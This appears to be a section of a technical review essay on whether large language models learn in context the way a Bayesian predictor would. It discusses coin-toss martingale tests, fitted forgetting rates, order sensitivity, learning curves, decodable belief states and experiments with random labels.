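No single test is enough to show that a predictor is Bayesian. For example, a predictor that moves its estimated probability of heads a tenth of the way towards 1 after heads, and towards 0 after tails, has the martingale property. From 0.6, it goes to 0.64 after heads and 0.54 after tails, which average to 0.6 when weighted by its predicted probabilities of heads and tails. But its estimate depends on the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads. Its uncertainty also doesn't keep shrinking, because every toss moves the estimate by the same fraction of the remaining distance.

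### Forecasts that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 tosses of a coin with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it repeatedly generate further tosses. They then checked whether early and late tosses had the same average, comparing the differences with the range that a Bayesian model would produce by chance.

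When the models generated 25 coin tosses, most results were within that range, though GPT-4's were outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100 tosses. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a Gaussian distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

Long simulations are a harsh test of an approximate predictor because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of leaving the task at each step accumulates. If that chance is 1%, a model leaves the task in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. They therefore kept most simulations short. The Gaussian failures occurred in runs only half as long as the data, so this accumulation can't explain all the failures.

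They also used the spread of the simulated frequencies to measure how quickly uncertainty about a fair coin shrank. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. A fractional posterior would be too wide by a constant factor but would still shrink at the Bayesian rate. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to that rate.

These models are now several generations old. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B and the newer OLMo 3 7B. They prompted the model to answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the context for the next. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

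The settled probabilities were often worse than the original ones. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when judged by the frequencies in its repeated answers. Starting the list with five answers sampled from the direct question restored accuracy to 78%. So the drift was a real change of prediction, caused only by the model's own output. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. For example, a model whose answers decayed into noise would also settle.

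### How many tosses does a model remember?

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Telling the models without instruction tuning how often the coin landed on heads hardly helped, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including example tosses in the prompt worked better. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, although even a hundred weren't enough to match the coin's bias fully. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones were no better at matching the bias from examples.

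To study the updates themselves, they used 100 tosses in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule that forgets. It keeps a count $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and multiplies both by $\gamma$ before adding each new toss:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

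With $\gamma = 1$, this is exact Bayesian prediction for a coin of unknown bias. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total weight of all past tosses, not counting what remains of the prior, never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the weight of the latest toss, so the model has an effective memory of $1/(1-\gamma)$ tosses.

| Model | Fitted γ | Memory, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
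| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations come from poor priors and not from faulty updates, but their own fits don't support this well. If the coin's bias is constant, a predictor that remembers only two tosses is updating wrongly, and a better prior wouldn't fix it. But the coin's bias did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for such changes would also discount old tosses. The fits therefore don't show that the models would forget as quickly if the bias were constant.

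This forgetting rule has the martingale property for every value of $\gamma$, so it would pass the test that Falck and colleagues emphasise, but it would fail the other two.

### What order sensitivity costs

The same examples in a different order often lead a language model to a different prediction. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, and ask how much log loss it costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ the average of $q_g$ over orders. Then

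$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

where $J$ is the cost of using one order instead of the average. If the Bayesian prediction is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.6 for half of the orders and 0.4 for the rest, the averaged prediction is perfect. Any single prediction still costs 0.020 nats.

They tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. After 256 binary symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions diverged from the Bayesian prediction by an average of 0.020 bits, and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 0.011 bits. With a four-symbol alphabet, the gaps were about twice as large. Averaging over orders reduced the binary gaps to 0.002 and 0.001 bits, which suggests that order accounts for most of the divergence.

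A gap of 0.020 bits per prediction would add up to 5.1 bits over 256 predictions, just above the 5-bit regret limit for 32 equally likely hypotheses. A short memory could also produce such a gap. If forgetting were the only error, 0.020 bits would correspond to a memory of roughly 16 of the 256 tosses, and 0.011 bits to about 27.

Averaging predictions over every order of the tosses hides forgetting. Each toss is the most recent one equally often, so even a predictor that remembers only the last eight tosses has an average prediction close to the overall frequency. "Bayesian in expectation" is therefore a weak property, because a procedure can have it while ignoring most of the data on any given prompt.

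Chlon and colleagues also compared the averaged predictions with raw frequencies, which give probability 0 to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After four symbols, the models' predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. But adding one to every count before computing frequencies matched the models nearly as well, and this is equivalent to Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior. So the comparison shows that the models smooth their counts, as any reasonable method would.

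Stronger evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, from which a linear decoder recovered the counts almost perfectly. Chlon and colleagues then copied a small part of these vectors from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the second prompt's prediction about 85% of the way to the first's, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model thus uses something like a sufficient statistic, though a non-Bayesian procedure could also use counts.

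Much of the order effect comes from position information. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance of Qwen's predictions across orders fell by a factor of 21. But its log loss rose by 0.020 nats, so its predictions became more consistent but not more accurate. Small transformers that they trained only on coin tosses also had position information, but their variance was at most about a millionth, compared with 0.005 for Qwen. Qwen is probably more sensitive to order because order matters in ordinary text, and a model trained on text learns to use it.

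The reduction in log loss from averaging over orders varies greatly between tasks. On 1,200 exam questions with eight examples each, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen's log loss by 0.0023 nats. When the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over the order of the passages lowered log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen, but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The shape of the learning curve

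Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked at how the probability of the correct answer rises with the number of examples $n$. In their simplified Bayesian account, the right task has prior $\rho_+$ and gives each correct answer probability $P_+$, while the alternatives have prior $\rho_-$ and give it $P_-$. The predicted probability is

$$\frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,cn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,cn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,cn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,cn}}$$

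where $c$ measures how much the model learns from each example. If $\rho_+$ is 0.1, $P_+$ is 0.8, $P_-$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 1, each example doubles the odds of the right task. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.44 without examples to 0.71 after five and 0.80 after ten.

They fitted this curve and three curves with no Bayesian derivation to seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors, relative to the mean probability, were 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On small networks trained on the synthetic documents of Xie and colleagues, the Bayesian curve extrapolated better. Fitted to the first 5% of the examples, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative.

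Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning, but don't claim to have proved that the models learn this way. Even a perfect fit would not show whether they follow Bayes' rule, because the curve multiplies the log-likelihood by $c$. Unless $c$ is 1, the curve describes a fractional posterior rather than Bayes' rule, although $c$ is partly there to allow for examples that contain several tokens or differ in how informative they are.

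### Harder hidden structure

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested frontier models on a harder problem than coin flips, which require only two counts. The models were given input-output pairs from a function on the integers 0 to 15 and had to predict the next output. The task also involves inferring whether the function is an involution, which returns every number to itself when applied twice. The paper reports that all the models became more certain with more examples and that their implied class probabilities moved in the right direction. Their calibration error was about 55 times that of a small network, but the comparison relies on rough estimates of the frontier models' probabilities and favours the small network, which was trained on exactly this distribution.

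*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of something like a posterior inside a general-purpose model. The researchers gave six open language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and trained linear decoders to recover the posterior over the Markov models' hidden states from the language models' internal vectors. At the best layers, the decoders explained 83% to 99% of the posterior's variance. When they replaced or steered the part of those vectors that the decoders identified, the models predicted about as well as before, whereas control interventions made predictions much worse.

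The posterior in this experiment is over the current hidden state, given the process that generates the data. The models also had to infer that process from the prompt, and a decoder for hidden states doesn't show how they did so. Balcells and colleagues therefore describe the result as approximating Bayesian prediction over a model inferred from the context. That is close to Bayesian prediction over a class of processes, but a network that estimated a single process and then tracked its states could produce the same evidence.

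### Why random labels can be harmless

In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels of the examples in prompts with random ones. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) recounts that this barely hurt the models' performance. The result seems to be a problem for any account in which a model learns a task from input-output pairs, because randomly labeled pairs don't show which outputs are correct for the task.

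Lin and Lee (2024) explain the result by distinguishing between a model using examples to retrieve a task it learned in pretraining and using them to learn a new one. Film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" identify the familiar task of judging sentiment even if the labels are wrong. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a similar distinction, made in 2023, between recognising a task, which works without correct labels, and learning a mapping that pretraining didn't provide.

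A Bayesian predictor performs retrieval if one hypothesis has a very high prior. Suppose the usual labelling rule gives the correct label probability 0.9 and a reversed rule gives it 0.1. Random labels favour neither rule on average, but they sometimes favour the reversed one by chance. If the prior odds are a thousand to one for the usual rule, 16 random labels lead the predictor to reverse its answers in 23% of prompts, compared with 4% if the odds are a million to one. The Bayesian reading of the result therefore requires a strong prior, but not an absurd one for a task as common as sentiment classification.

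Examples can also change a model's predicted probabilities without changing its accuracy. A Bayesian predictor might include the hypothesis that labels are random, with a prior a hundred times smaller than that of the usual rule. If eight of 16 labels are correct, the posterior odds are 35 to 1 in favour of randomness, and the probability of the correct label at the query falls from 0.9 to about 0.51. Accuracy doesn't change because the correct label is still the more likely one. Experiments on labels therefore need to report probabilities to test a Bayesian account.

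Later results support both retrieval and learning. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in prompts for two models that process audio. The models followed the required output format as well as before, and the paper concludes that they use examples mainly to find out which labels and format to use. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), lists flipped labels among the factors that influence performance. Flipped labels are a much stronger signal than random ones. In the example where the odds favour the usual rule by a million to one, seven consistently flipped labels are enough to overturn them.

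*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) varied how much evidence each example provides about the task. Five transformers trained for the experiment identified the task faster when the examples were more informative. The paper also attributes the benefit of good examples in its language experiments to how informative they are about the task, not just how many there are, which is what a sum of log-likelihoods implies.

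*In-Context Fixation* argues against the Bayesian view. When every example had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the labels were five nonsense words, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on "dog". According to *In-Context Fixation*, a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. This is true only if the learner's hypotheses fix the label words in advance. If the hypothesis class includes unfamiliar label words, the words in the prompt would be the most likely answers. The effect of identical labels would also be explained by a class that includes the rule "always give this label". The experiments show that models readily infer the set of possible answers from the prompt, which a Bayesian predictor might also do.

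### Word problems about probability

A prompt can also state the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the evidence, and ask for the posterior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with eight invented classes of proteins and six possible experiments. The prompt contained every distribution needed for the calculation. They tested several generations of models, from Qwen2.5 32B to the 2026 models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

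When the models had to answer immediately, all of them failed. After six experiments, they gave the true class a probability that was on average over 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. When the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models could reason in writing first, their posteriors were almost exact. On a harder version of the task without a closed-form answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the output of a simulation it hadn't run. Given a Python environment, it wrote the simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

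This tests whether a model can set up and work through Bayes' rule, which is a different skill from predicting the next item in a list. Qwen2.5 comes close to the Bayesian prediction for coin sequences, yet its 32-billion-parameter version fails the protein problem. Written reasoning also changes the computation because the network runs again for every token it writes, so a correct written derivation is no evidence that a single pass through the network weighs hypotheses. In a related result, Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities models stated in separate conversations usually contradicted one another. Within one conversation, where earlier answers were visible, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory probabilities in only 10% of cases.

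### A strange prior or a different procedure

The strongest argument that large language models make approximately Bayesian predictions starts from the fact that they are trained to predict text, not coin tosses. In text, lists end, habits change, and the order of items often matters. An exact Bayesian predictor for such data would drift in long simulations, discount old tosses and react to the order of examples, as the ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' theory can. On this view, the models fail the tests because their prior is unusual, and the small gaps on coin data and the decodable posteriors are evidence of Bayesian updating.

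As with the regression networks, this defence explains little if we choose the prior after seeing the results in order to fit them. Every predictor that gives probabilities to whole sequences is trivially Bayesian, because its predictions are the Bayesian predictions for a class that contains only itself.

The rival view is that models follow a non-Bayesian procedure, such as keeping recency-weighted counts and copying the format of earlier answers. The resulting predictions look Bayesian when averaged over many orderings of the examples. This view would explain why curves with no Bayesian derivation fit equally well, and why models react to order even when it is irrelevant. But it also has to explain Balcells and colleagues' results, and simple counts don't determine the posterior over hidden states.

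A long run of tosses from one unchanging coin could distinguish the two views. A Bayesian predictor with a prior over how often the coin changes would gradually put more weight on low rates of change. Its memory should therefore lengthen, so that $\gamma$ fitted around toss 800 is closer to 1 than $\gamma$ fitted around toss 50. It should also take longer to adapt to a sudden change after 800 stable tosses than after 50. A procedure with a fixed rate of forgetting would have the same memory throughout and adapt equally fast in both cases.

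If memory lengthens, researchers could estimate the model's prior over rates of change from these runs alone, then use it without refitting to predict how the model responds to shuffled tosses and how its forecasts drift in simulation. A single prior that predicted all these results would be strong evidence for Bayesian updating, but the rival view would explain them better if each test needed a different prior.
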